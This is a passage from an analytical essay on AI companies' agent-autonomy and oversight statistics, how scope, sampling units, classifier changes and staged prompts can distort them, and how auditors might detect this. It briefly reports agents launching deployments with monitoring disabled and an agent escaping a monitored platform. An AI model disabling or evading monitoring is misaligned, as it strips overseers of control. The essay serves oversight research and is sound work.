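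| Fully automatic interactive sessions | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |
| Background sessions, all fully automatic | 500 | 2,000 |
| Fully automatic share of all sessions | 47% | 72% |

If the company publishes a figure for interactive use alone, it reports a fall from 20% to 15%, even though the share across both modes rises from 47% to 72%. The whole rise comes from the growth of background work. If the mix had stayed at year 1's two interactive sessions to one background session, the year 2 rates would have given an overall share of 43%.

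Even the fall to 15% may come from a change in which sessions the figure covers. Suppose that in year 1 users had moved 59 of the fully automatic interactive sessions to background mode because it was more convenient. That would leave 141 fully automatic sessions out of 941 in interactive mode, or 15%, although the agents did the same work. A company could cause this deliberately by suggesting background mode to anyone who switches on auto-approve.

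### Limits that companies have disclosed

AI companies already publish figures with narrow scopes, and they often say so. Anthropic's chart captions state that its data on turn length, auto-approval and interruptions cover only interactive Claude Code sessions. Its later study of novices and experts has the same limit. The choice is sensible because interruption rates can't be measured when no one is watching the agent.

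*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This excludes background agents, so the ratio for all agents is at least six to one. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday is similar but covers only its research organisation.

Some figures cover only certain users. Anthropic's auto-approve rate for people with around 750 sessions comes from accounts opened after 19 September 2025. The study appeared in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Someone who took a year to reach 750 sessions might supervise the agent differently.

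Anthropic's oversight figures, including the automated check on every action, cover its most-used internal platform. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in "most" of the settings where it deploys them. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%.

The unmonitored remainder may matter out of proportion to its size. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". Once an agent leaves the monitored platform, the statistic no longer covers it, so a company could truthfully report 100% coverage of its main platform in the same week that an agent escaped from it.

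The dates a figure covers matter most when its denominator fluctuates. Anthropic's estimate that safety accounts for 6% of its research computing covers only 13 to 20 July 2026. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing power, and then a 40-unit training run ends. The next week, safety's share is 6 of 60 units, or 10%, though the safety work hasn't changed. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't directly show how much effort the company puts into safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training.

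EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that about 12% of AI research computing went to AI-driven research in the same July week. A month later, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research. A reader could take either number for "the share of research that AI leads", but the 12% is a share of computing power and the 26% is a share of kinds of work.

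The unit that a company samples also affects the result. Anthropic sampled its public API activity by tool call, and notes that this over-represents work with many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits. Suppose half of all calls belong to long jobs and half to short ones, and that a person is involved in 67% of the calls in long jobs and 87% of those in short ones (Anthropic's figures for its most and least complex tasks). Human involvement is then 77% by call. But if a long job takes ten times as many calls as a short one, only one job in eleven is long, and in the average job a person is involved in 85% of the calls. A company that wanted to look well supervised could therefore raise its figure by eight points by sampling jobs instead of calls.

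Readers sometimes change the unit of a statistic. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of *companies* using Claude did so for "full task delegation", but Anthropic's figure was that 77% of business customers' API *uses* were automation. A few very large customers could produce most of the automated uses, so the share of uses is weak evidence of how many companies delegate whole tasks.

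Finally, some activity is left out because it is rare. Anthropic's privacy rule, for example, prevents it from reporting activity that comes from too few customers. The most ambitious uses of agents probably start with a handful of customers, so such a rule could miss them at first. A company could keep the rule and still publish the total amount of excluded activity and its average autonomy score.

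### A line of research that AI leads throughout

An average can mislead even when it covers all of a company's research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may still be slightly involved in most of the research while AI leads every task in one line of it. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with 100 tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. The company would report 26% whether AI led 26 tasks in each line or all 100 tasks in two lines and 60 spread across the other eight.

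In the second case, agents in two lines choose the experiments, run them, judge the results and plan the next round. Pistillo and colleagues call this a closed loop and treat it as effectively automated improvement of AI. That may be too strong, because people still approve the results at AL4. Whether the loop is closed depends on how good those approvals are, so a seeded-error test would be most useful in these two lines.

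Anthropic found that no measured part of its research had reached AL5, but every task in a line of research could still be at AL4. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish the automation level of each category of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, but its index already sorts work into 378 categories, so a breakdown by category looks feasible.

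The company could easily avoid a strict flag by having a person lead a single task, such as a monthly planning meeting. The number of lines in which AI leads at least 90% of the tasks would be harder to manipulate, and it would reveal little about the company's plans, since "two lines out of ten" doesn't identify either line. But the company would still decide where one line ends and the next begins, so it could hide an AI-led line by merging it with a large human-led one.

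### Self-driving cars in California

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every year how many miles the cars drove and how often they had a *disengagement*. According to VentureBeat, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counted a disengagement when a car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because the "safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology, and newspapers and investors used them to compare companies.

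The companies reported these figures themselves, so they decided when safety had required a takeover. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* praised the data but said companies had "serious wiggle room". Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* noted that one company might report an event and another omit a nearly identical one. Engineers also sometimes disengaged the system on purpose to check it.

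The scope of the reports caused as much trouble as the definition. Consumer Watchdog's *Experts* explains that they covered only public roads in California, leaving out private test sites and other states. Some companies relied more on simulation, which added no miles to the reports. Fortune (2017) counted 21 companies with permits but only 11 that filed reports. Tesla had sold its Autopilot driver-assistance system since October 2015 but did not test self-driving cars on California's public roads until 2016, when it used four.

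Where a company tests could by itself greatly change its result. Suppose its cars drive 50,000 miles on motorways in California with 5 disengagements and 10,000 miles in cities there with 50, or about one disengagement per 1,100 miles overall. If the company moves its city testing to Arizona, its California report will show one per 10,000 miles, about nine times better, with the same cars and software. A company might well choose another state for its weather or laws, so the move wouldn't prove that it wanted a better figure.

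General Motors' Cruise and the startup Aurora also objected, saying in a Reuters story reposted by MacDailyNews (2020) that disengagements were not an accurate or relevant measure of their progress. They had an interest in saying so, but their complaint fits what outside critics had found. A company that tested on hard streets and reported every doubtful case would look worse than one that tested on easier streets and left doubtful cases out.

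California has since dropped the measure. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV (2025) said it preferred to count cases in which a test driver took over after a system failure that affected the driving, because companies had been over-reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new rules also require data on stuck vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

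Hard braking is a good addition because the car's sensors can record it without anyone deciding whether it was important, but someone still has to judge whether a failure affected the driving. The DMV regulates driving only in California, so the new measures probably do little about companies that test in other states.

### OpenAI's revenue with and without its partners

Accountants have worked on questions of scope for much longer than AI companies have, and their figures are still hard to compare. On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reported that OpenAI had given investors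 a figure of almost $50 billion for September.

The gap between the two stories came from how companies count sales through partners, such as cloud providers that sell access to AI models. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the $30 as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which in this example would be $70.

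Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on how a company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Mills's sources said the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. That was reasonable to want, but the number circulated without an explanation of what it covered, and readers took it for OpenAI's own measure.

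Autonomy figures can also leave out agents that customers run through a partner. The API data in Anthropic's Economic Index come only from its first-party API, the one it runs itself, so they exclude agents that customers reach through a cloud provider, even though Anthropic counts those sales in full as revenue. A company may have good reasons for this, such as contracts that limit which data it can see, but its revenue and autonomy figures then cover different sets of customers.

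### Checking the two-year example for gaps

A *coverage ratio*, the agent activity a figure covers divided by the company's total, would show how much the figure leaves out. In the example, the interactive figure covers 1,000 of 1,500 sessions in year 1, or 67%, and 1,000 of 3,000 in year 2, or 33%. A company can change its session count by splitting or merging sessions, so computing power or *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would be a better measure. If a background session uses five times as many tokens as an interactive one, coverage measured in tokens falls from 29% in year 1 to 9% in year 2. Few readers of "15% fully automatic, covering 9% of agent tokens" would conclude that the company's agents had become less autonomous.

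A reader can also use the ratio to calculate the worst case. In year 2, the fully automatic share of all sessions was between 5%, if no background session was fully automatic, and 72%, if all of them were. The range for year 1 was 13% to 47%. In this example, the worst case happens to be the true figure in both years. A regulator could assume the worst case until the company provides data on the background sessions, which would give the company a reason to widen the scope voluntarily.

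The company could still shrink the total by leaving out partners' customers, subsidiaries or its own test runs, and each exclusion would raise the coverage ratio. It could also make its interactive agents wordier so that they used more tokens. Billing records are a better starting point for the total, because a company needs them to get paid, but they don't cover agents that work for the company itself. To count those, an outsider would have to examine the company's computing logs. Such a check can easily be dropped, as happened in the review where METR was to check Anthropic's safety computing. The Korean summary of Anthropic's metrics suggests two requirements for verifying a split of computing power that would also suit a coverage ratio. The company should publish its category definitions with the figures, and someone should rerun the classifier on a random subsample.

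A breakdown by mode shows what is in the missing part, but only if it includes the number of sessions. Suppose the company publishes only the rates, which fall from 20% to 15% in interactive mode and stay at 100% in background mode. A reader would assume that the overall share fell slightly, when it rose by 25 points. Publishing the session counts too would prevent this mistake. It would also reveal the transfer of 59 sessions from interactive to background mode, since the background count would rise from 500 to 559 while the overall share stayed at 47%.

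The interactive and background modes need definitions too. If a user gives an agent an instruction, turns on auto-approve and goes to bed, the session is interactive, but for most of the night it differs little from a background one. The company could address this by reporting sessions with no human input after the first instruction as a separate group.

Neither the coverage ratio nor the breakdown helps if the company picks the dates. Suppose that in year 2 the example company's agents work for 50 weeks, with 20 interactive sessions in each, and that all 2,000 background sessions fall in 40 of those weeks. A figure for any one of the other ten weeks could include all the company's agents, with a coverage ratio of 100%, and still be 15%. The company wouldn't need to look for a quiet week, because a convenient one might coincide with a holiday or a software upgrade.

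A calendar fixed in advance, such as the second week of every quarter, takes away that choice. But the company would know the dates and could easily postpone non-urgent background jobs until the week was over. Counting continuously avoids the problem, and logging whether each session was fully automatic is cheap enough to do all year. Grading thousands of tasks is more expensive, so a company may be able to afford only a week's worth each quarter. It could then keep records for the whole quarter and let an auditor pick the week at random after the quarter ends.

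## Rules that make a set of indicators harder to game

If an auditor waits until the quarter has ended to pick which week is measured, the company still measures the same thing but can't prepare for that week. Other reporting rules also make distortion harder without changing what is measured, but all of these rules have drawbacks.

### Measures with different weaknesses

Chan and colleagues list limitations for each of their 14 metrics. Staff surveys on how much AI speeds up work are cheap, but the answers are subjective. METR thought Anthropic's February survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Lists of what agents may do without approval are easy to compile, but staff may grant exceptions freely. The share of research spending that goes on computing power should rise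 as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when a company starts a larger training run.

Chan and colleagues consider the metrics most useful in combination, since one can make up for another's weakness. Combining them also makes gaming harder. A company that wants to look less automated could spend an afternoon coaching its staff to understate automation in surveys, but to lower its computing share it would have to misstate accounts that it also uses for budgeting and tax. A regulator should therefore value figures that somebody else already relies on, even if they track autonomy less closely.

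Another of the 14 metrics avoids the argument over whether AI "leads" or "collaborates". After a major decision, such as launching a training run, researchers tick every statement that applies, such as that AI generated the options people chose from, or that people adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes. An engineer who picks from an agent's proposals ticks the first statement, whatever autonomy level the company assigns to the task. Researchers may still understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

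Adding measures doesn't help if one trick distorts them all. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on tests. Average turn length, maximum turn length and session length would make a similarly poor set, because scheduled restarts shorten all three.

### Pairs that pull in opposite directions

The best figure to publish alongside another is one that gets worse when the company games the first. Extra prompts raise the share of actions that people confirm, but they also tire reviewers, who then catch fewer planted faults. Moving long runs to an unreported product shortens the average run but lowers the coverage ratio. When an English hospital delayed follow-up appointments to see new eye patients sooner, a published count of late follow-ups would have revealed this trade-off.

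Pairing indicators reduces the reward for gaming. In the earlier model, the company relabelled nine points because each one brought the full reward. If each relabelled point also worsened a second figure by 0.8 points, and the regulator gave both figures equal weight, the company would relabel only 1.8 points. It would still make its one point of real reduction.

This works only if readers see both figures, and headlines rarely have room for two. A regulator could require a company to publish both wherever it uses either. Combining them into one score would be a mistake, because the company could then make up for a bad figure by improving the other if that was easier. Manheim notes that separate figures make it harder to compare organisations or reward them. That is a drawback for a regulator that wants a simple threshold.

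### Numbered definitions

A versioning rule requires every published figure to have a version number that identifies the unit, classifier prompt and scope used to produce it. If a company changes any of the three, it issues a new version and publishes the old and new series side by side for a while, as national statistical agencies often do when they revise a method.

Anthropic's figures for the share of its code that AI writes show why this is useful. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June post on AI that develops AI, gives two figures for about the same time. Anthropic's leaders had estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of its code, including scripts and experimental code, while the post's own figure, for lines merged into production, is over 80%. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote. By September it reported more than 90% for merged code. Comparing that with the leaders'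 estimate would show no change, but the merged-code figures rose by about ten points.

Baselines need version numbers too. The post says in one place that engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, and in another that they merge eight times as much as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold against both baselines. This is presumably a slip that a numbered definition would have made easy to spot.

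The overlap between versions also lets readers extend the old series. Suppose AI leads 26% of tasks under version 1 and 18% under version 2 in the same quarter, and 21% under version 2 in the next quarter. The version 1 estimate for that next quarter is 26 × 21/18, or about 30%. This assumes that the ratio between the versions stays the same, which gets less plausible as the work changes.

Each version of the indicators should also specify the method of analysis in advance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A company that chose its method after seeing the results could report almost no acceleration or almost a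 tripling of speed.

Running two versions takes little extra work when an AI model does the grading, but doubles the work when people do. A company could also issue new versions so often that no series lasted long enough to show a trend. A regulator could allow one change a year, apart from corrections, and require the company to announce it before calculating the new results.

### Keeping the company uncertain

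Manheim discusses three ways to stop people from preparing for a measure. The simplest is to keep the measure secret. Secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what earns rewards, and it suits measures that the evaluator uses once and then replaces, like exam papers. It would work badly for most autonomy figures because the company supplies the data and can guess the measure from what the regulator asks for. It would work much better for the list of planted faults.

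The evaluator can also publish a list of measures and choose from it at random. Suppose a regulator collects 12 figures and each year bases its decisions on three of them, picked at random. Gaming one figure costs the company 1 unit and earns it 3 if that figure is picked. If the company knew in advance that the figure would be picked, it would gain 2. With random selection, the expected reward is 3 × 3/12 = 0.75, which is less than the cost. A real reduction in autonomy would still be worthwhile, because it would improve most of the 12 figures at once. However, random selection can look unfair, particularly to a company whose worst figures are picked.

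Finally, the evaluator can wait until the end to settle part of the measure, for instance by choosing the weights or discarding clearly distorted figures. The evaluator may abuse this discretion, and companies learn late what counted. Manheim suggests limiting the discretion to some parts of the measure and giving it to someone with no direct involvement. The evaluator can also commit in advance to a random procedure and run it at the end, as with the auditor's choice of week.

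### Figures that run out of room

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. That share is now so close to its maximum that it would barely rise even if AI took over far more of the research.

Counting lines of code avoids the ceiling, but Anthropic warns that it measures "quantity over quality" and that an eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. If investors or regulators reacted to the figure, however, the company would have an incentive to raise it.

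Capability tests saturate too. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The last few percent of automation may matter most. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could do nearly all of the research while one human activity, such as setting its direction, holds back the rest. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically but would barely change the share of research done by AI. A company whose AI does nearly all the work should therefore report what people still do. A fall in human-written code from 10% to 5% is easier to notice than a rise in AI-written code from 90% to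 95%, and a description of the remaining 5% would be more useful than either number.

The set of indicators should also phase in a replacement for an old figure. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, so a good replacement would be the share of merged changes that a person reviewed, together with the share of errors those reviewers catch. A rule should set the date, for example a year after the old figure passes 90%, so that a company can't retire a figure just as it becomes embarrassing.

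### When a company proposes its own measure

Companies know their agents better than regulators do, so a regulator will want them to suggest measures. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) worked out when someone under evaluation gains by pointing out a new measure. The "agents" in the title are people or firms, not AI systems.

In this model, an evaluator offers a company a price for completing a task. The company knows what the task will cost it, while the evaluator knows only how costs vary between tasks. The evaluator sets one price, and the company accepts if its cost is lower. The company also knows of a measure related to the cost, and the evaluator doesn't know this measure exists. Before the evaluator sets a price, the company decides whether to reveal the measure. If it does, the evaluator can check the measure for each task and set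 the price accordingly.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a completed task is worth 150 to the evaluator. At a price *p*, the company accepts with probability *p*/100, so the evaluator maximises (*p*/100)(150 − *p*) and offers 75. The company's average profit per offer is 28.1. The company could now reveal one of two measures:

- **A marker for tasks that cost more than 80.** The evaluator pays 100 for these and still pays 75 for the rest. The company's average profit rises to 30.1, because it can now accept expensive tasks that it used to refuse.
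- **A marker for tasks that cost less than 20.** The evaluator pays only 20 for these and 85 for the rest. The company's average profit falls to 23.1.

Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of cost distributions, as long as the task is worth neither too much nor too little to the evaluator. The company gains by revealing measures that identify its highest-cost cases and hiding those that identify its lowest-cost ones. In a simulation based on a week of Boston ride prices, drivers also did better if they hid a marker for the shortest trips and revealed one for the longest.

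A regulator might allow an AI company more leeway if its agents are harder to supervise closely. Companies would then volunteer evidence that supervision is impractical on complex tasks and say little about where it would be easy. They don't always behave this way. Anthropic volunteered its estimate of how few API actions are irreversible, which suggests one area where supervision would take little effort.

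The model assumes that the company can't lie about the measure or withhold it only when the value is unfavourable, and that the evaluator can verify every value. Neither assumption holds for most autonomy figures today. According to Lorica, even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. A regulator can sensibly adopt a company's own measure if outsiders can recalculate it from the logs and the company commits, before it knows the results, to publishing it for every product and quarter. The regulator should also ask which measure would identify the cases where supervision is cheap.

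### Five indicators and four manoeuvres

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. The following specification does this for a set of five:

1. **Time-weighted run length:** the share of covered agent time in unattended stretches of more than an hour, after the joining rule has put split runs back together.
2. **Level distribution:** the share of tasks at every automation level.
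3. **Catch rate:** the share of faults planted by an outsider that reviewers catch.
4. **Coverage ratio:** covered agent time divided by all agent time. Records that don't identify their run count as uncovered.
5. **Agent-hours per substantive human input,** in stretches of more than an hour.

Suppose a company's agents work 10,000 hours in a quarter, and its figures cover 8,000 of them. Half of the covered time falls in 800 unattended stretches of five hours, each of which begins with one substantive input. Of 1,000 graded tasks, 260 are at AL4, 650 at AL3 and 90 at AL2 or below. Reviewers catch 40% of planted faults. The company then tries four manoeuvres:

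- **Relabelling:** it rewords the grader's prompt so that 80 tasks move from AL4 to AL3.
- **Splitting:** in half of its long stretches, it restarts the agents every 30 minutes and stops recording which run they belong to.
- **Nominal confirmation:** halfway through each long stretch, it asks the user to choose between two options and recommends one. Users almost always accept the recommendation, but the choice counts as a substantive input.
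- **Scope:** it moves 100 AL4 tasks, with 2,000 hours of long stretches, to a platform that the figures don't cover.

| Scenario | Time in long stretches | AL4 / AL3 / AL2 or below | Catch rate | Coverage | Agent-hours per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 26 / 65 / 9% | 40% | 80% | 5.0 |
| Relabelling | 50% | 18 / 73 / 9% | 40% | 80% | 5.0 |
| Splitting | 33% | 26 / 65 / 9% | 40% | 60% | 5.0 |
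| Nominal confirmation | 50% | 26 / 65 / 9% | 30% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Scope | 33% | 18 / 72 / 10% | 40% | 60% | 5.0 |
| All four | 20% | 9 / 81 / 10% | 30% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Real change in 80 tasks | 50% | 18 / 73 / 9% | 40% | 80% | 3.8 |

Relabelling changes only the level distribution. The last row shows what would happen if engineers actually took back decisions in the same 80 tasks, assuming these contain 240 of the long stretches and people add one substantive input to each. The level distribution is the same as after relabelling, but agent-hours per input fall from 5.0 to 3.8. If a company reports the shift in levels but no fall in agent-hours per input, it needs to explain why.

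Adding "continue?" prompts to split records would change nothing, because the joining rule ignores them. The company therefore has to break the links between records, which lowers its coverage by 20 points. Moving work out of scope has the same effect on coverage, so a reader who sees the fall can't tell which of the two happened but knows to ask about the missing 2,000 hours.

Nominal confirmation requests halve agent-hours per input. If people had really doubled their supervision, the catch rate should have gone up. In the example, it falls from 40% to 30% because the extra questions tire the reviewers, but even an unchanged 40% would be suspicious.

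Together, the four manoeuvres make the company look less autonomous, with AI appearing to lead 9% of tasks instead of 26%. They also hide one another. The staged choices reduce agent-hours per input, which makes the relabelling look like a real change. Only the catch rate and the coverage ratio still point the other way, so outsiders who can measure only two of the five indicators should measure these.

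Indicators are also harder to game if the reader makes the pessimistic assumption that all uncovered time falls in long stretches. Long stretches then make up 60% of all agent time in every row of the table.

### Objections

Some objections concern privacy, because the joining rule depends on what people wrote to their agents, and some of Chan and colleagues' metrics would track what researchers do on their screens. The five indicators need only totals, which an AI classifier can produce without any person reading the messages. An auditor checking the classifier will still need to see some real messages, perhaps from staff or customers who have agreed to share them.

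Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect it confidentially and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. But industry-wide figures can hide gaming. If one of four equally large companies relabels work to move its figure by eight percentage points, the industry average moves by only two. The regulator would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the industry-wide ones.

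Adding noise is another option. For each line of research, a company could report truthfully with some probability whether AI leads it throughout, and otherwise give a random answer that is "yes" as often as the true answers are overall. Outsiders couldn't be sure about any single line, but the total would be right on average. Wang and colleagues show that both sides can be better off with a noisy measure than with none, because a company may agree to share a noisy figure when it would conceal an exact one. An auditor should add the noise, since a company that added its own could blame the noise for any awkward result.

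Most of the work of reporting is in measuring the catch rate. Run length, coverage and agent-hours come from logs, and an AI model can grade the tasks. But measuring the catch rate requires planted faults, and someone has to design each one. About 400 a quarter would be enough to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 30%, while 100 would be too few. That is a lot of work for a small company, so it would make sense to limit the requirement to the developers of the most capable models.

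A stronger objection is that it is too early to standardise these indicators. Manheim argues that introducing a mediocre measurement system prematurely is often far worse than having none, and Chan and colleagues expect their metrics to need updating. But most of those metrics record automation only after it has happened, so waiting for better ones could leave little time to act. A compromise is to start publishing the indicators now without attaching penalties to the results, so that companies have little reason to distort the first few years of data.

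Such restraint may not last. Manheim describes a British phonics test designed to find children who were struggling to read, which soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. A regulator could guard against this by promising at least a year's notice before any figure triggers a penalty.

Finally, companies may make their products worse to improve their figures, most obviously by adding pointless prompts. The specification gives no credit for a "continue?" prompt and doesn't count confirmations, so replacing them with an automated check that blocks more of the dangerous commands doesn't worsen a company's figures. Staged choices still lower agent-hours per input, so a regulator should reward a lower figure only if the catch rate doesn't fall.

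A limit on unattended work would still discourage companies from building agents that can safely work for longer, and it could also become a target. Manheim cites the rules on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as they could.

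## Testing reported figures for signs of gaming

When an airline schedules its crews right up to the legal maximum, many shifts end just under the limit and few go over it. Autonomy figures can show the same pattern, and outsiders can look for it if a company publishes the distribution of its runs. Other tests require the company's logs or the cooperation of its staff.

### Crowding below a threshold

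Suppose a regulator demands extra safeguards for any run longer than an hour, and a company publishes the number of its runs in five-minute bins. Economists test for crowding by estimating how many runs each bin would hold if the threshold didn't exist. They then add up the surplus in the bins just below it:

excess = Σ (n_j − ĉ_j)

Here n_j is the number of runs logged in bin j, and ĉ_j is the number predicted by a smooth curve. The curve passes through bins far enough from the threshold that nobody had a reason to alter their counts. In this invented example, those counts fall by ten per bin.

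| Run length | Predicted runs | Logged runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 minutes | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 55–60 minutes | 100 | 240 | +140 |
| 60–65 minutes | 90 | 30 | −60 |
| 65–70 minutes | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| 70–75 minutes | 70 | 30 | −40 |
| 75–80 minutes | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The excess of 140 runs is too large to be chance, which typically moves a count of 100 by about ten in either direction. The bins above the hour are also 140 runs short, which suggests that runs of 60 to 75 minutes now end a little early. If the company had instead split 70 runs of nearly two hours in half, the 55–60 bin would still hold 140 extra runs, but only 70 would be missing, and the gap would be near the two-hour mark.

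A company that cut all its long runs into half-hour pieces would create a spike at 30 minutes and none near the threshold, so an analyst has to look at the whole distribution.

England's four-hour target for emergency departments is a good precedent for testing figures for gaming. From the mid-2000s, the government expected hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and departures rose sharply in the last minutes before the limit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the size of that spike to estimate the target's effects. Doctors admitted some patients they would otherwise have sent home, apparently to meet the target. But the affected patients also waited about 20 minutes less, and deaths among them fell by about 14%, which the economists attribute mainly to the shorter waits.

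Crowding therefore shows that people responded to a threshold, and the response may be good. In the example, agents might now stop at 58 minutes to have a person check their work. If so, agent-hours per substantive human input should fall, and reviewers should catch at least as many planted faults as before. The crowding might also come from a one-hour limit in the product itself. To test for this, an analyst could check whether the crowding began before the regulator announced the threshold, and whether it moves if the threshold changes.

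Companies rarely publish enough detail for this test. For turn length, Anthropic reported the median and 99.9th percentile, with other percentiles in an appendix, but a short list of percentiles can easily miss a spike. A company that reports one AI-led share per quarter publishes only four numbers a year, too few to show crowding.

### Jumps and mismatches

A figure can also shift suddenly on the day a definition changes. Suppose the share of tasks that AI leads rises by one point a month and reaches 26% in June. A new grader prompt takes effect on 1 July, and July's share is 19%, eight points below the 27% the trend predicted. People usually take weeks to change how they work, so the new prompt probably caused the sudden drop.

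Some real changes are as sudden as those caused by a new grader prompt. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August, the share of actions that people approve could have dropped overnight. But a real change should also appear in other measures on the same date, whereas a new grader prompt affects only the labels.

The test also needs daily data. Anthropic plots its longest turns as a seven-day rolling average. This is a sensible way to smooth a noisy series, but it makes a one-day jump look like a gradual rise over a week.

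An analyst can also compare figures that should move together. If a company's reported agent run time falls by 30% while the computing power its agents use rises by 20%, each reported hour uses 71% more computing power (1.2 ÷ 0.7 = 1.71). A switch to a larger model could explain this, and the company should be able to show when it switched. If it can't, some agent hours have probably gone unreported.

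Anthropic's figures for August allow a similar comparison. Its automated checks made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 230 million a week. Pistillo and colleagues infer 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which gives about two to five actions per transcript. That seems low, since a single prompt in Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average. The most likely explanation is that the counts cover different things. The checks cover one platform, while the transcripts may come from several, and a subagent may get its own transcript. A company could settle such questions by publishing the units it uses.

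### Running the old classifier on new work

With access to logs, an auditor can separate a change in behaviour from a change in definition. Suppose a company reports that AI led 26% of tasks in the first quarter and 18% in the second, and that it changed its classifier in between. The auditor runs the old classifier on the second quarter's tasks and gets 25%. The reported drop then divides into two parts:

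- change in the work: 25% − 26% = −1 point
- change in the classifier: 18% − 25% = −7 points

The auditor should also run the new classifier on the first quarter's tasks. If that gives 20%, the change in the work accounts for two points of the drop and the change of classifier for six. The two calculations differ because switching classifiers affects some kinds of task more than others, and the mix of tasks has changed. In both, most of the drop comes from the classifier.

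This is only possible if the company keeps the old classifier, both the model and the prompt. If it has retired the model, running the old prompt on a newer one may give different answers. An old classifier can also misclassify kinds of work that didn't exist when the company wrote it, so the auditor needs some tasks that people have rated by hand.

An auditor can rerun the numbered versions of each definition and also try definitions the company never used. Suppose a run-time figure depends on three choices: whether to count idle time, whether to join sessions, and whether to include subagents. These choices give eight possible definitions. If the published figure is the lowest of the eight, that is weak evidence of gaming, since a company choosing at random would get that result one time in eight. If the company's figures for four unrelated indicators are all the lowest of eight, chance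 would produce that only once in 4,096 cases. In practice, definitions overlap, so the real odds are less extreme.

### Re-rating a random sample

The auditor can also have people rate tasks again. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a share of 26% to within three points requires a sample of 3.84 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.0009, or about 820 tasks. A margin of one point would require about 7,400. Anthropic drew its index from about 15,000 tasks, and a sample of 780 would be enough for the three-point margin on a list of that size.

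Tasks from the same project tend to resemble one another, so each extra one adds less information. If the sample contains ten tasks from each project and they are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the auditor needs 1.9 times the basic sample, or about 1,560 tasks. Measuring a change between two quarters to within three points takes roughly twice the basic sample in each quarter, because both estimates contain error. If two people each spend 15 minutes on a task, even the basic sample takes 410 hours, about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

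Adding raters can't settle a disagreement about where collaboration ends and the AI starts to lead. The sample gives an estimate of the share that the auditor's raters would call AI-led, with a known margin of random error, but any bias the raters have in common stays in the estimate.

The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list, and computing logs are a good source. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing power with details of each job, including which agent started it and which other agents it started. Those links would also help an auditor rejoin split runs. They also propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as unrelated to improving AI capabilities, with a third party verifying the disclosure. The projects would be drawn at random in proportion to the computing power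 they use.

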